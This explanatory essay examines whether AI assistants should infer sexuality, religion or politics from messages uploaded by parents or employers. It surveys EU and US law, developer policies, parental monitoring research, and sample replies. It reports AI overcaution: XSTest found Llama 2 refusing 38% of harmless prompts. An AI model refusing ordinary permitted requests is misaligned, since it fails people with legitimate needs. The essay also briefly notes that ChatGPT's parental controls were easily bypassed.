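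Norway, which isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR, took a similar approach. Its regulator fined Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers, partly because the data belonged to these special categories. An appeal court upheld the fine in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Grindr pays 26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing*.

In 2025 the European Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have removed the protection for inferred traits by limiting Article 9 to data that reveal a trait directly, but the Commission dropped that change from the proposal it published in November.

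#### The ban on sorting people by their faces

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in restricting the use of biometric data. Article 5(1)(g) bans *biometric categorisation* (using data about people's bodies or movements to assign them to groups) when its purpose is to infer their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, sex life, race or trade union membership. The ban has been in force since February 2025 and applies even if the person consents. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

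The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out five conditions, all of which must be met:

- Someone is selling, supplying or using an AI system.
- It is a biometric categorisation system.
- It sorts people individually, not as a group.
- It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
- Its aim is to infer one of the listed traits.

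The guidelines' examples of banned systems include one that "claims to be capable" of deducing someone's religion from their face or tattoos, so a system can be banned even if it doesn't work. The ban doesn't cover categorising people by their clothes, accessories such as scarves or crosses, or social media activity. The guidelines also treat written text as non-biometric when discussing emotion recognition, though typing rhythm counts as biometric data.

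The AI Act's ban therefore covers some of the weakest evidence and leaves out the strongest. An employer may not use software to guess from a job applicant's jaw whether she is a lesbian. The ban doesn't stop him from using the same software to guess from her posts, although the GDPR probably does. The distinction makes some sense, because people can choose what they post but can't avoid showing their faces.

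It is less clear how the ban applies to a general assistant. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose, and OpenAI didn't design ChatGPT to sort people by sexual orientation. A company could argue that a manager's misuse doesn't turn its assistant into such a system. But the ban also covers use, and a manager who uploads staff portraits and asks which of them look gay has given the assistant that purpose. The guidelines don't settle the question, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they aren't binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal wouldn't have changed the Act's list of prohibited practices.

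#### Delivery riders and other platform workers

The EU law that deals most directly with employers' inferences protects only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer a worker's political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation from any personal data. It also bars those systems from processing workers' private conversations. These protections apply from the start of recruitment, so they cover applicants too. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 7 would cover an inference from a rider's chat messages or from a habit of logging off at prayer times.

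Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were slow. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions to take effect a month late, on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. A German courier who works through an app will eventually have an explicit protection that an office worker at H&M lacks, though the GDPR should give the office worker much of it.

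### What American law forbids

US law restricts how employers act on traits such as religion or sexuality more than how they learn of them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating because of religion or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation. Gerald Bostock had lost his job with a Georgia county after he joined a gay softball league. The court reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has treated him differently because of his sex.

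Title VII doesn't forbid a manager to ask an AI whether an employee is gay or Muslim. But a manager who acts on the answer can break the law even if the answer was uncertain. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing chain had rejected Samantha Elauf, who wore a headscarf to her interview. She hadn't said she wore it for religious reasons, but the interviewer guessed that she did. The Supreme Court held that rejecting an applicant to avoid accommodating their religion can be illegal even if the employer acts on an unconfirmed suspicion. An AI's answer that an applicant is "probably Muslim" could easily give an employer such a suspicion. Lower courts disagree about whether someone can sue when the employer guessed the wrong religion.

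#### When the employer is religious

Title VII lets religious organisations prefer employees who share their religion, whatever the job. In 1987 the Supreme Court applied this to a building engineer at a gym run by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, who was fired for not meeting the church's standards for entering its temples. The *ministerial exception*, derived by courts from the First Amendment, stops ministers from suing religious employers for discrimination at all. In 2020 the Supreme Court applied it to two Catholic school teachers because they taught religion and prayed with their pupils.

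Judges still disagree about whether religious employers may reject gay people for jobs that aren't ministerial. Which jobs count as ministerial can also change. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for World Vision, a Christian charity that had withdrawn a job offer from Aubry McMahon after she mentioned that she was married to a woman. The job was in customer service, but the court treated it as ministerial, partly because the staff prayed with donors.

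These rules give religious employers a lot of freedom to choose their staff. They have less need for secret inference because they can state their requirements and ask applicants whether they meet them. The same freedom makes secret inference more dangerous for employees, who may have no legal remedy if the answer is wrong. If a straight teacher at a religious school loses her job because an assistant inferred that she was a lesbian, the ministerial exception might prevent a court from hearing her case.

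#### Politics depends on the employer and the state

Political views are the trait that models infer best from ordinary text, and American employees have the least legal protection for them. Title VII doesn't mention them, and in many states a private company can legally fire someone for how she votes, though California and New York, among others, protect at least some political activity. An employer in a state without such protections could therefore ask an AI to identify the Democrats on its staff, then fire them.

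Government employees are better protected because the First Amendment generally stops public employers from punishing people for their political allegiance, except in jobs where allegiance is a reasonable requirement, such as a senior adviser's. This protection applies even when the employer is wrong about an employee's politics. In 2006 Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective in Paterson, New Jersey, picked up a yard sign for a mayoral candidate because his bedridden mother wanted one. Other officers saw him with it, and his superiors, who supported the sitting mayor, demoted him the next day. He wasn't involved in the campaign. The city argued that it couldn't have violated his political rights because he hadn't exercised any, but in 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that he could sue because his employer had demoted him for what it believed was political activity. In a state without similar protections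 for private employees, a private company could legally have demoted him for the same reason.

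## What AI developers' rules say and what their systems do

The law mostly lets a father upload his daughter's messages to an AI assistant, but it doesn't require the assistant to interpret them. Whether he gets an answer depends largely on the company that built the assistant. AI companies publish two main kinds of rules. A *usage policy* lists what customers may not do with a product, and the company can suspend people who break it. A *model specification* describes how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

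### Anthropic's rules about watching people

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using its Claude models in any system that categorises people by biometric data to infer their political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. The wording closely follows the ban in the EU's AI Act, but Anthropic's rule applies to customers everywhere. A mother who uploads a photo of her son and asks whether he is gay is doing roughly what the rule forbids, although one question may not count as a "system".

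Text messages aren't biometric data, so a different rule matters more for them. Anthropic's customers may not "target or track" people without their consent by monitoring their communications, online activities or associations, which includes analysing data already collected. Taken literally, that covers a father who has an AI analyse two years of his daughter's messages. But Anthropic's examples are facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations, and a father who asks one question may not think he is tracking her. The policy allows analysis with consent, but doesn't address whether a parent can consent for a child. Many American courts allow parents to do so for recorded phone calls.

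Another rule forbids creating or installing tools that monitor a device without its owner's permission. The owner of a 15-year-old's phone is often the parent who bought it. A mother who owns her son's phone could therefore install such a tool without breaking this rule, but she would still break the rule on tracking if he hadn't consented.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page from the first half of 2026, is more specific. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites or opening files. Customers may not use agents to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent", or to analyse personal information to create profiles based on protected attributes or sensitive characteristics. The ban on profiles has no exception for good motives or for parents, and it comes closer than anything in the main policy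 to forbidding people to ask an AI to infer someone's sexuality, religion or politics. Anthropic presents these rules as illustrations of how the main policy applies to agents, so it is unclear whether they cover a father who pastes messages into a chat.

Anthropic's policy is more explicit about employers. It classes hiring, promotion and the evaluation of a worker's behaviour as high-risk uses. A qualified person must review the AI's recommendation, and the worker must be told that AI was involved. However, these requirements don't apply to internal summaries and analysis that fall short of a final recommendation. A manager who asks for a summary of an employee's chats could rely on that exclusion, though the ban on tracking people without consent would still apply. The policy also forbids discrimination based on attributes such as religion and sexual orientation, but its list, much like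 American employment law, omits political views.

This version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, some prompted by new kinds of surveillance misuse. None of its rules mentions parents who ask about their own children.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, leaves more to Claude's judgement. It asks Claude to still care about the well-being of people in a conversation who aren't giving it instructions, such as the other side in a negotiation. It also lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values to weigh. A daughter whose father uploads her messages isn't taking part in the conversation, but it would be strange to give her less consideration because she is absent. Claude is also supposed to imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose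 the best response for all of them, which is the reason for giving them all the same answer. But the constitution also treats needless refusals as a real downside, so it doesn't say which answer is best here.

### OpenAI's exception for text the user supplies

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban classifying individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. Unlike Anthropic's biometric rule, the ban isn't limited to faces and voices.

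In the edition of its Model Spec published the same month, OpenAI (2025) told its models to decline requests for people's private or sensitive details, including details already published online. Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models could override this instruction. In the examples, which were about contact details, a model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. None of the examples involved a parent or an inferred trait.

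The same edition contained an exception that is important for parents. A model should usually summarise, translate or classify text the user supplies, even if the result contains sensitive personal data. It should use only what is in the text, without inferring missing parts of content it would otherwise withhold. OpenAI reasoned that someone who already has the text gains little from having it transformed.

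If a boy has written "I'm gay" to a friend, the exception covers a summary of the conversation. If he hasn't, his mother is asking for information the text doesn't contain, which the exception seems to rule out. But she could ask the model to classify her son's messages by the writer's likely orientation, and the exception allows classification. The Spec included no example that would settle which reading is correct.

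OpenAI's reasoning works for a single page that the mother has read. It is much weaker for 20,000 messages she hasn't read, because she might never find the sentence in which her son comes out, even though she has access to it. It hardly works at all for an inference about her son, because she doesn't have that information until the AI produces it.

The Spec also told models to assume that users have the right to share whatever they upload, because OpenAI's terms forbid violating other people's rights. So although the usage policy prohibits a father from inferring his daughter's religion, the model assumes that he is following the rules. Within the conversation, her protection depends mainly on her father obeying terms he has probably never read, though OpenAI said it might take further precautions outside the model.

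#### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, meaning that a model should understand what people want instead of following their words literally. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new editions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute limits. The new edition puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information as a reason for rules that nobody can override, which should help the child a little.

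The emphasis on intent could favour either side. A mother who asks whether her son is gay may want to know how to stop him feeling alone, and a model could offer to help with that. But OpenAI also warns that a model risks being paternalistic if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may raise things she has overlooked, such as how her son would feel about her finding out this way, but it should not treat its guess about what she would decide as her decision. This is sensible advice about the mother, but it doesn't settle how much her son's wishes should count when they conflict with hers.

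A new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec is more relevant. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that models should distinguish what a user said from what they themselves inferred, and should respect Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity". In OpenAI's example, a woman has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, and the model mustn't reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. If a father had discussed his son's sexuality with ChatGPT, the same principle should stop it from mentioning this in a later email to the boy's uncle. But the section governs what a model does with information its user has given it, and doesn't address whether the father should have had his son's messages.

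Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A frightened mother asking an AI about her son's messages is a difficult case. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so even a clear rule wouldn't guarantee how a model would answer her.

| Request | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) |
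|---|---|---|
| Does my son look gay in this photo? | Probably forbidden | Decline |
| Summarise his messages, one of which states that he is gay | Unclear, depending on what counts as tracking | Allowed |
| Do his messages suggest that he is gay? | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, since models may classify text but not fill in what is missing |
| Which of my staff seem to be Muslim, judging by their chats? | Probably forbidden | Unclear, for the same reason |

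These are readings of general rules, and either company might interpret its own differently.

#### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers' policies are shorter and leave more questions open. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (2024) forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also forbids automated decisions made without human supervision that harm people's rights in areas such as employment. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models (2025) explicitly forbids users from inferring private or sensitive information about individuals unless they have obtained the legal right to do so. Whether a father may do this for his child therefore depends on the law, which in many places lets him look for such information. xAI's acceptable use policy (2025) forbids users from violating anyone's privacy but doesn't specify whether guessing someone's religion counts as a violation.

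### How OpenAI scored these refusals

Companies also publish *system cards*, reports on how they tested a model before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers questions about people's traits in its section on voice conversations, where a user might play a recording and ask about the speaker.

OpenAI divided questions about a speaker into two categories. *Ungrounded inference* means inferring something that the audio alone couldn't reveal, such as the speaker's religious beliefs, political attributes or sexual preference. *Sensitive trait attribution* means inferring something that the audio plausibly could reveal, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions of the first kind and to hedge its answers to the second, for example by saying that a speaker sounds British.

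An early version of GPT-4o handled 60% of the test questions correctly, and the released version 84%. A model could fail either by guessing at someone's religion or by refusing to discuss an accent, and the combined score doesn't show which happened more often. A guess that a teenager is gay could be dangerous for them, while a refusal to discuss an accent would only annoy someone. The test also used voices, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a folder of messages. GPT-4o is now old, and its score doesn't show how current models behave.

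The categories also fit messages badly. All three sensitive traits count as ungrounded when the only evidence is a voice, because the sound of a voice doesn't reveal them, but a text message can state them outright. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V (2023), an earlier model that accepted images, defined ungrounded inferences more generally, as those that the information supplied by the user doesn't justify. Under that definition, reporting a plain statement isn't ungrounded. The definitions deal with weak evidence, so they give a model no reason to withhold what a boy has told one friend about his sexuality, religion or politics.

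### What parents can see of a teenager's own chats

Teenagers also confide in AI assistants, so companies must decide what to tell their parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory, but can't read the conversations. If OpenAI's software and human reviewers find signs of a serious safety risk, such as possible self-harm, the company may alert the parent, but it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

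This is very close to the middle position. OpenAI tells parents about danger and keeps the rest private, and the teenager can know the arrangement in advance, as doctors recommend. People who think parents are entitled to know can object that a company is deciding what parents learn about their own child, and that they may hear about a problem only once it is severe. The controls are also easy to avoid. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, got around them within minutes in October 2025 by logging out and creating a new account.

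The opposite worry is that even a brief alert may expose a child. If a girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because she has stopped believing in God, her parents may learn only that she could be at risk, but they will ask her why. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought this was better than staying silent. That seems right when a child may be suicidal, provided someone has thought about children whose parents cause their distress.

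In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Under these principles, the model should put safety ahead of other goals and encourage teenagers to seek support from people they know. The principles cover conversations with teenagers, not those in which a parent asks about one.

If a boy tells ChatGPT that he is gay, OpenAI won't show his mother the conversation. But if he tells a friend by text and his mother uploads the thread, the 2025 Spec lets ChatGPT summarise it for her, even though he may have expected at least as much privacy from the friend. OpenAI controls what ChatGPT does with the thread, just as it controls its own records, though it doesn't control his mother's access to his phone.

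In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI assistant and AI characters, but not the conversations themselves. OpenAI alerts parents to a danger and leaves out most of the subject matter, whereas parents using Meta's list would see the subject whether or not there was any danger. How much they learn depends on the labels. A devout father would learn very little from "health and relationships", but "sexuality" or "leaving a religion" would be enough to start an argument, even if his daughter had only been writing an essay. Parents who want to know more could fairly complain that broad labels are useless, but narrow labels are the ones a closeted teenager would fear.

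### How models respond when someone asks

The experiments on accuracy also suggest that models often answer such requests, at least when a researcher asks. In Staab and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, even the model that refused most often did so only about a tenth of the time. Distressing subjects in the posts, rather than the invasion of privacy, seem to have prompted some of those refusals.

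Models have refused more firmly when asked about faces, but in tests by Datta and colleagues, the image models that refused to identify who was gay still redrew faces to fit the stereotype. So a model that refuses a direct question may still apply the same stereotype in another task.

These experiments don't show how a model would respond to a mother asking about her son. The researchers typically told models to give a label, often from a fixed list with no room to hedge, whereas a parent would write an anxious paragraph and ask follow-up questions. The researchers also didn't vary who was asking, so the results don't show whether "I'm his mother" makes a model more willing to answer, more careful or neither.

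#### An experiment that would test a parent's claim

A better experiment would use invented families, since uploading real children's messages would repeat the problem under study. For each family, researchers would write four versions of the same conversation, changing only the lines that bear on the trait: one with no clue, one with a stereotyped clue, one with a plain statement and one with an obvious joke. They would ask the AI system about sexuality, religion and politics separately, with three questions for each: whether the person has the trait, whether the person is in danger, and what the messages say overall.

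The same question could also come from six different requesters: someone who gives no role, the mother of a nine-year-old, the mother of a 15-year-old, an employer, a pastor, or the person who wrote the messages. Each requester would have 36 combinations of trait, question and evidence. Researchers who didn't know which requester had asked would then record whether the model named the trait, hinted at it, reported only what the text stated, declined but helped with safety, or refused altogether.

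Suppose a model names the trait in 20% of replies when the user gives no role, and claiming to be a parent raises this to 30%. The number of replies needed from each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

Nine invented families would provide 324 replies per requester, or 1,944 in all, which a company could generate cheaply before each release. Replies about the same family would resemble each other, so more families would be better. The researchers should also let the "parent" push back after a refusal, since many real parents would. They should test the finished app as well as the model behind it, because the app may add its own instructions and memories.

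The experiment should also check whether a model's refusals could out a child, which can happen if it refuses more often when the child is gay. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time when the boy in the messages is gay and 20% of the time when he is straight, because it is more likely to refuse when messages mention a boyfriend. A refusal then multiplies the odds that he is gay by 4.5, which raises a 7% probability to about 25%. His mother would learn slightly more from that refusal than from a "yes" on the 80% test.

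### When assistants refuse too much

Refusing more often would reduce some of these risks but would also fail people with ordinary questions. *XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tested for this problem with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including some that ask for private details about fictional characters. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the prompts outright. That model is long out of date, but it made these mistakes by reacting to alarming words instead of the request, and the same problem could easily affect questions about sexuality or religion.

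An assistant that refused requests containing the word "gay" would repeat the mistake Gaggle made with its keywords. It might refuse to help a mother whose son came out to her last night understand the long message he sent her. It might also refuse to help a father work out whether a stranger is threatening his daughter, because the stranger mentions her religion.

Refusals may be hardest to justify when the teenager himself is asking. A 16-year-old who isn't sure about his feelings might paste in pages of his diary and ask whether he could be bisexual, but his father could paste in the same pages and pretend to be him. OpenAI's 2025 Spec deals with a similar problem in political persuasion. If a man asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it may offer him general arguments but not ones tailored to him. OpenAI thought that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing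 as the person they wanted to manipulate.

The same approach to the diary would have the assistant discuss how people come to understand their sexuality without guessing the writer's orientation. That would give the father nothing he could use against his son. The boy would lose little by not getting a guess, given the evidence about accuracy, but he might also miss out on a close reading of a diary he has not dared to show anyone else.

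## What a worried parent can be offered instead

A mother who gets no answer from an AI assistant is still worried and still living with her son. How the assistant could help her depends partly on how parents normally learn about their teenagers' lives, which psychologists have studied closely since 2000.

### How parents find things out

Before then, many researchers believed that parents who monitored their teenagers kept them out of trouble. Television advertisements spread the idea, including one with the line "My kid doesn't smoke. How do I know? I ask!" But most studies had measured monitoring by asking how much parents knew, as Tilton-Weaver and Marshall explain in *A Historical Overview of the Field*. Researchers had assumed that parents who knew a lot must have been checking.

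Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr tested that assumption in 2000 with 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. They separately measured how much the parents knew, how often they asked questions, what rules they set about reporting plans, and how much the child told them. Parents' knowledge depended most on what the child told them. Stattin and Kerr called this telling voluntary, although Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note that only one of their questions measured willingness. Their measure of telling therefore also includes what a girl reports because she would otherwise be grounded.

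Later studies mostly agree. Liu, Chen and Brown (2019), in *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?*, combined 32 studies of young people aged 10 to 18. They calculated how closely parents' knowledge was correlated with what children told them and with four things parents do:

| | All studies | Studies that followed families over time |
|---|---|---|
| The child tells them | 0.52 | 0.42 |
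| Parents are warm | 0.42 | 0.44 (one study) |
| Parents set and enforce rules | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Parents ask | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Parents use guilt, shame or withdrawal of love | −0.21 | not given |

The differences within the right-hand column aren't statistically significant, so the case for waiting to be told instead of asking is weaker than the other column suggests. Parents also have some influence over how much their teenagers tell them. In Liu and colleagues' model, warmth and rules together accounted for about 44% of the variation in disclosure.

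These figures all concern where teenagers go, what they do and whom they see. A boy might tell his mother all of that about a party without telling her which guest he was attracted to.

The evidence is mixed on whether teenagers tell their parents more when their parents ask more. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* found that within a family, more asking was related to more telling and vice versa. Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, followed 1,215 teenagers in eight countries from age 13 to 16. Asking predicted more telling only when the researchers left out the questions about keeping secrets. Parents who used guilt and withdrew love made their teenagers feel overcontrolled, and those teenagers later told them less.

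*Adolescents' Perceptions of Privacy Invasion in Reaction to Parental Solicitation and Control* (Hawk, Hale and colleagues, 2008) reports that teenagers can also experience ordinary questions as prying. According to an overview of Swedish research, *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, parents' questions can make things worse where the relationship is already poor. A kind question therefore seems reasonable in a family that gets on, but riskier otherwise.

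Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) defend monitoring with a good reply to Stattin and Kerr in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* They accept that most of what parents know comes from their children, but argue that monitoring can work without teaching parents anything. For example, a boy who knows his mother could check his phone's location may stay away from a house where people sell drugs, even if she never checks. In the few studies that tested this, parents' knowledge accounted for only 6% to 34% of the link between monitoring and how well the child did.

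That is a reason to let a teenager know about some kinds of supervision. It gives little support to a mother who secretly uploads her son's messages, because he can't be deterred by supervision he doesn't know about. If he is gay or has stopped believing in God, there is no misconduct to deter, and knowing he was watched would at most teach him to hide it better.

### Whether prying backfires

The claim that snooping leaves parents knowing less comes largely from the psychologist Skyler Hawk and colleagues. In *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), they followed 497 Dutch teenagers, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. The teenagers' increased secrecy explained the link for mothers but not for fathers. Hawk told Nautilus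 in *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids* that highly intrusive behaviour "is ultimately going to backfire" on parents.

The study measured what teenagers felt, not whether anyone had read their messages. A son who never finds out about a search may not become more secretive, and his mother does know more that evening. *“Snooping” as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy* acknowledges that snooping might uncover extra information. But the mother can't easily use what she found without revealing how she found it.

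Another explanation is that secretive children make their parents suspicious, so the parents start to pry. Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues, in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, questioned 244 Dutch teenagers three times, three months apart. A standard analysis weakly supported both explanations. Feeling invaded predicted later secrecy (standardised effect 0.11), and secrecy predicted later feelings of invasion (0.08).

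That analysis mixes differences between families with changes in one child. Teenagers who generally felt more invaded also kept more secrets, with a correlation of 0.65, but this could reflect families that had never got on. When Dietvorst and colleagues instead compared each teenager with his or her own usual level, they found that teenagers felt less invaded after a period of unusual secrecy (−0.39 and −0.27 over the two intervals), perhaps because their parents had backed off. Feeling invaded no longer predicted later secrecy.

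Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, applied the same method to 289 Chinese teenagers at six-month intervals and got a different result. When teenagers felt that their parents were invading their privacy more than usual, they later told their parents less and kept more secrets. Their secrecy didn't predict whether they later felt more invaded.

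The two studies differ in country and in the time between questionnaires, and either difference might explain why they disagree. Neither found that children who became more secretive went on to feel more invaded, so both count against the idea that secrecy provokes snooping. One good study supports the idea that snooping causes secrecy, and one counts against it.

Open checking may be less of a problem. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) surveyed 525 Dutch pairs of parents and teenagers. Almost all the parents (99.6%) used digital tools to check at least one of those three things. Most teenagers accepted this, though they accepted location tracking less. Tracking was unrelated to teenagers' well-being but more common among overprotective parents. The survey didn't cover private messages, which teenagers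 would probably guard more closely than their marks.

### Advice for parents who suspect a child is gay

The best-known guidance comes from the Family Acceptance Project at San Francisco State University, which produced the research on acceptance and rejection described earlier. Its founder, Caitlin Ryan, writes in a 2023 guide to its resources that before the project began in 2002, services saw families as rejecting and worked only with the young people. The project also works with parents. In *How New Research Helps Parents Cope With Gay Kids*, Ryan told EDGE Media Network that many of them think being gay is sinful but love their children, and that "we're not there to change their beliefs".

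The project's booklet *Supportive Families, Healthy Children* is meant for parents to read from a child's early years, "long before they realize that their child might be gay", so it is unusually suitable for a mother who doesn't know whether her son is gay. Some of its advice, such as welcoming a child's gay friends or insisting that relatives speak respectfully, applies either way. Stopping an uncle's jokes about gay people would help her son if he is gay and do him no harm if he isn't.

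PFLAG, an American organisation that began in the 1970s as a support group for parents of gay children, encourages parents to show that they would be accepting and to let the child decide when to talk. The American Academy of Pediatrics focuses its advice on what parents should do after a teenager comes out, starting with an affirming response.

Advice for religious parents varies more. The US Catholic bishops' *Always Our Children* (1997, revised in 1998) upholds the Church's teaching against gay sex but tells parents not to reject a gay child. It advises parents of teenagers not to presume that their child is gay, which is close to what an assistant should do. Ryan and Robert Rees have written a version of the Family Acceptance Project's booklet for Latter-day Saint families. By contrast, Focus on the Family's house rules restrict what a gay son may say at home.

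In 2013, Linda Robertson, an evangelical mother, described what happened after her 12-year-old son Ryan told her he was gay. She and her husband urged him to change, believing that love required this. He later left home and became addicted to drugs. They reconciled with him, but he died after an overdose at 20. One family's story can't show what caused his addiction, but it does show that a parent's sincere statement that she loves her son reveals little about what she will do.

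Few researchers have tested programmes for parents, and those programmes mostly serve parents who already know their child's sexuality. Parents who watched *Lead with Love*, a film by David Huebner and colleagues, online reported more confidence afterwards. Gary Diamond and colleagues (2012) tried a form of family therapy with ten suicidal lesbian, gay and bisexual teenagers, whose suicidal thoughts became less severe. Neither study had a comparison group. Huebner's team later ran a small randomised trial on helping parents teach gay and bisexual sons about safer sex. The advice to signal acceptance and wait is sensible, but nobody seems to have shown in a trial that it makes children come out sooner or happier.

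### Doubts about faith and arguments about politics

Parents who fear that a child has stopped believing have fewer sources of support. Recovering from Religion, an American charity, mainly helps doubters rather than their parents, and most advice for parents comes from religious organisations that hope to keep the child in the faith.

Even that advice often favours listening. The Fuller Youth Institute, an evangelical research centre in California, surveyed young people leaving church youth groups and found that those who had felt free to express doubts tended to have stronger faith. In *Families and Faith* (2013), the sociologist Vern Bengtson reported that, among about 350 families studied over 35 years, children who felt close to their parents, especially their fathers, were more likely to share their religion. These are correlations, and leaving the faith may itself make a child less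 close to a devout father. Still, they give a father who wants his child to keep the faith a reason not to start with an interrogation.

The American group Braver Angels runs workshops on talking to relatives who hold opposing political views. A parent can usually just ask a teenager what she thinks about an election, and an assistant can help him ask without starting a fight.

### A mother asks about her son's sexuality

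Suppose a mother pastes in two months of her 15-year-old son's messages and asks whether he is gay. She adds that he has been quiet lately. The messages contain no sign of danger. A good reply might read:

> I don't say whether anyone is gay based on their messages, whatever the messages contain, because people should be able to decide for themselves whether to discuss that. What made you start wondering? Besides being quiet, has he changed in other ways, such as his sleep, his marks or how he feels about school? I found no threats, talk of self-harm, or adults asking him for pictures or secrets in what you pasted, but I can only see these messages. If he talks about wanting to die or seems afraid of someone, it's important to ask him about it the same day and call his doctor or a crisis line, or emergency services if he's in immediate danger. A car journey may be an easier place to talk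 than sitting face to face. You could say, "You've seemed quiet lately. You don't have to tell me why, but I'd like to hear about it if you ever want to talk, and I won't be angry," and then change the subject. Do you think he'd believe the part about not being angry?

When the assistant declines to tell a parent whether their son is gay, it gives a reason that holds in every case. "I can't tell from messages" would be false if the boy had written "I'm gay" to a friend. "That's his news to share" would be worse, because it suggests that he is gay.

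The assistant then asks whether the mother has noticed any changes in her son, rather than asking for clues to his sexuality. A change such as a sudden fear of school matters whatever the explanation. The assistant also tells her that it found no obvious threat in the messages, which may have been most of what she wanted to know. It says what it looked for, so she won't mistake the check for a promise that he is safe.

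The suggested opening contains no question, so the boy doesn't have to lie or confess. Changing the subject lets him ignore it without an awkward silence. The last question is for her benefit. If she realises that he has heard her mock gay people on television, she may decide to work on that before promising not to be angry, since the promise will achieve little if he doesn't believe it.

The assistant hasn't criticised her for reading his messages. If she uses it to plan the conversation, it should bring up the messages then and ask whether she intends to tell him she read them. He might find out anyway, and then her assurance that he needn't explain himself would sound insincere.

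### A father asks about his daughter's faith

A Catholic father pastes in his 15-year-old daughter's messages and asks whether she still believes. The parish needs to know by March whether she will be confirmed in May. The messages contain no sign of danger.

> I don't say what anyone believes based on their messages, whatever the messages contain, because people should be able to speak for themselves about their faith. Has something happened that worries you, or is it mainly that the deadline is getting closer? You may not need to know what she believes to settle the confirmation. You could ask her when you're alone together, "Would you like to be confirmed this year, or would you rather wait? You don't have to give me a reason," and then give her a few days. I'd wait until she has answered to tell her what your own confirmation meant to you. I found no threats or talk of self-harm in these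 messages, and nobody pressing her to keep secrets or run away, but they won't show everything. If she seems afraid of someone, or stops eating or sleeping, I'd talk to her about that separately and contact her doctor. If she might hurt herself, that shouldn't wait for a better moment.

The assistant helps the father decide about his daughter's confirmation by suggesting that he ask whether she wants to be confirmed now or wait, and tell her she doesn't have to explain. A girl who believes may also want to wait, because she is shy or her best friend is being confirmed next year, so "I'd rather wait" doesn't reveal whether she believes. She could still agree to be confirmed to please him, but hearing that she may wait without explaining makes that a little less likely.

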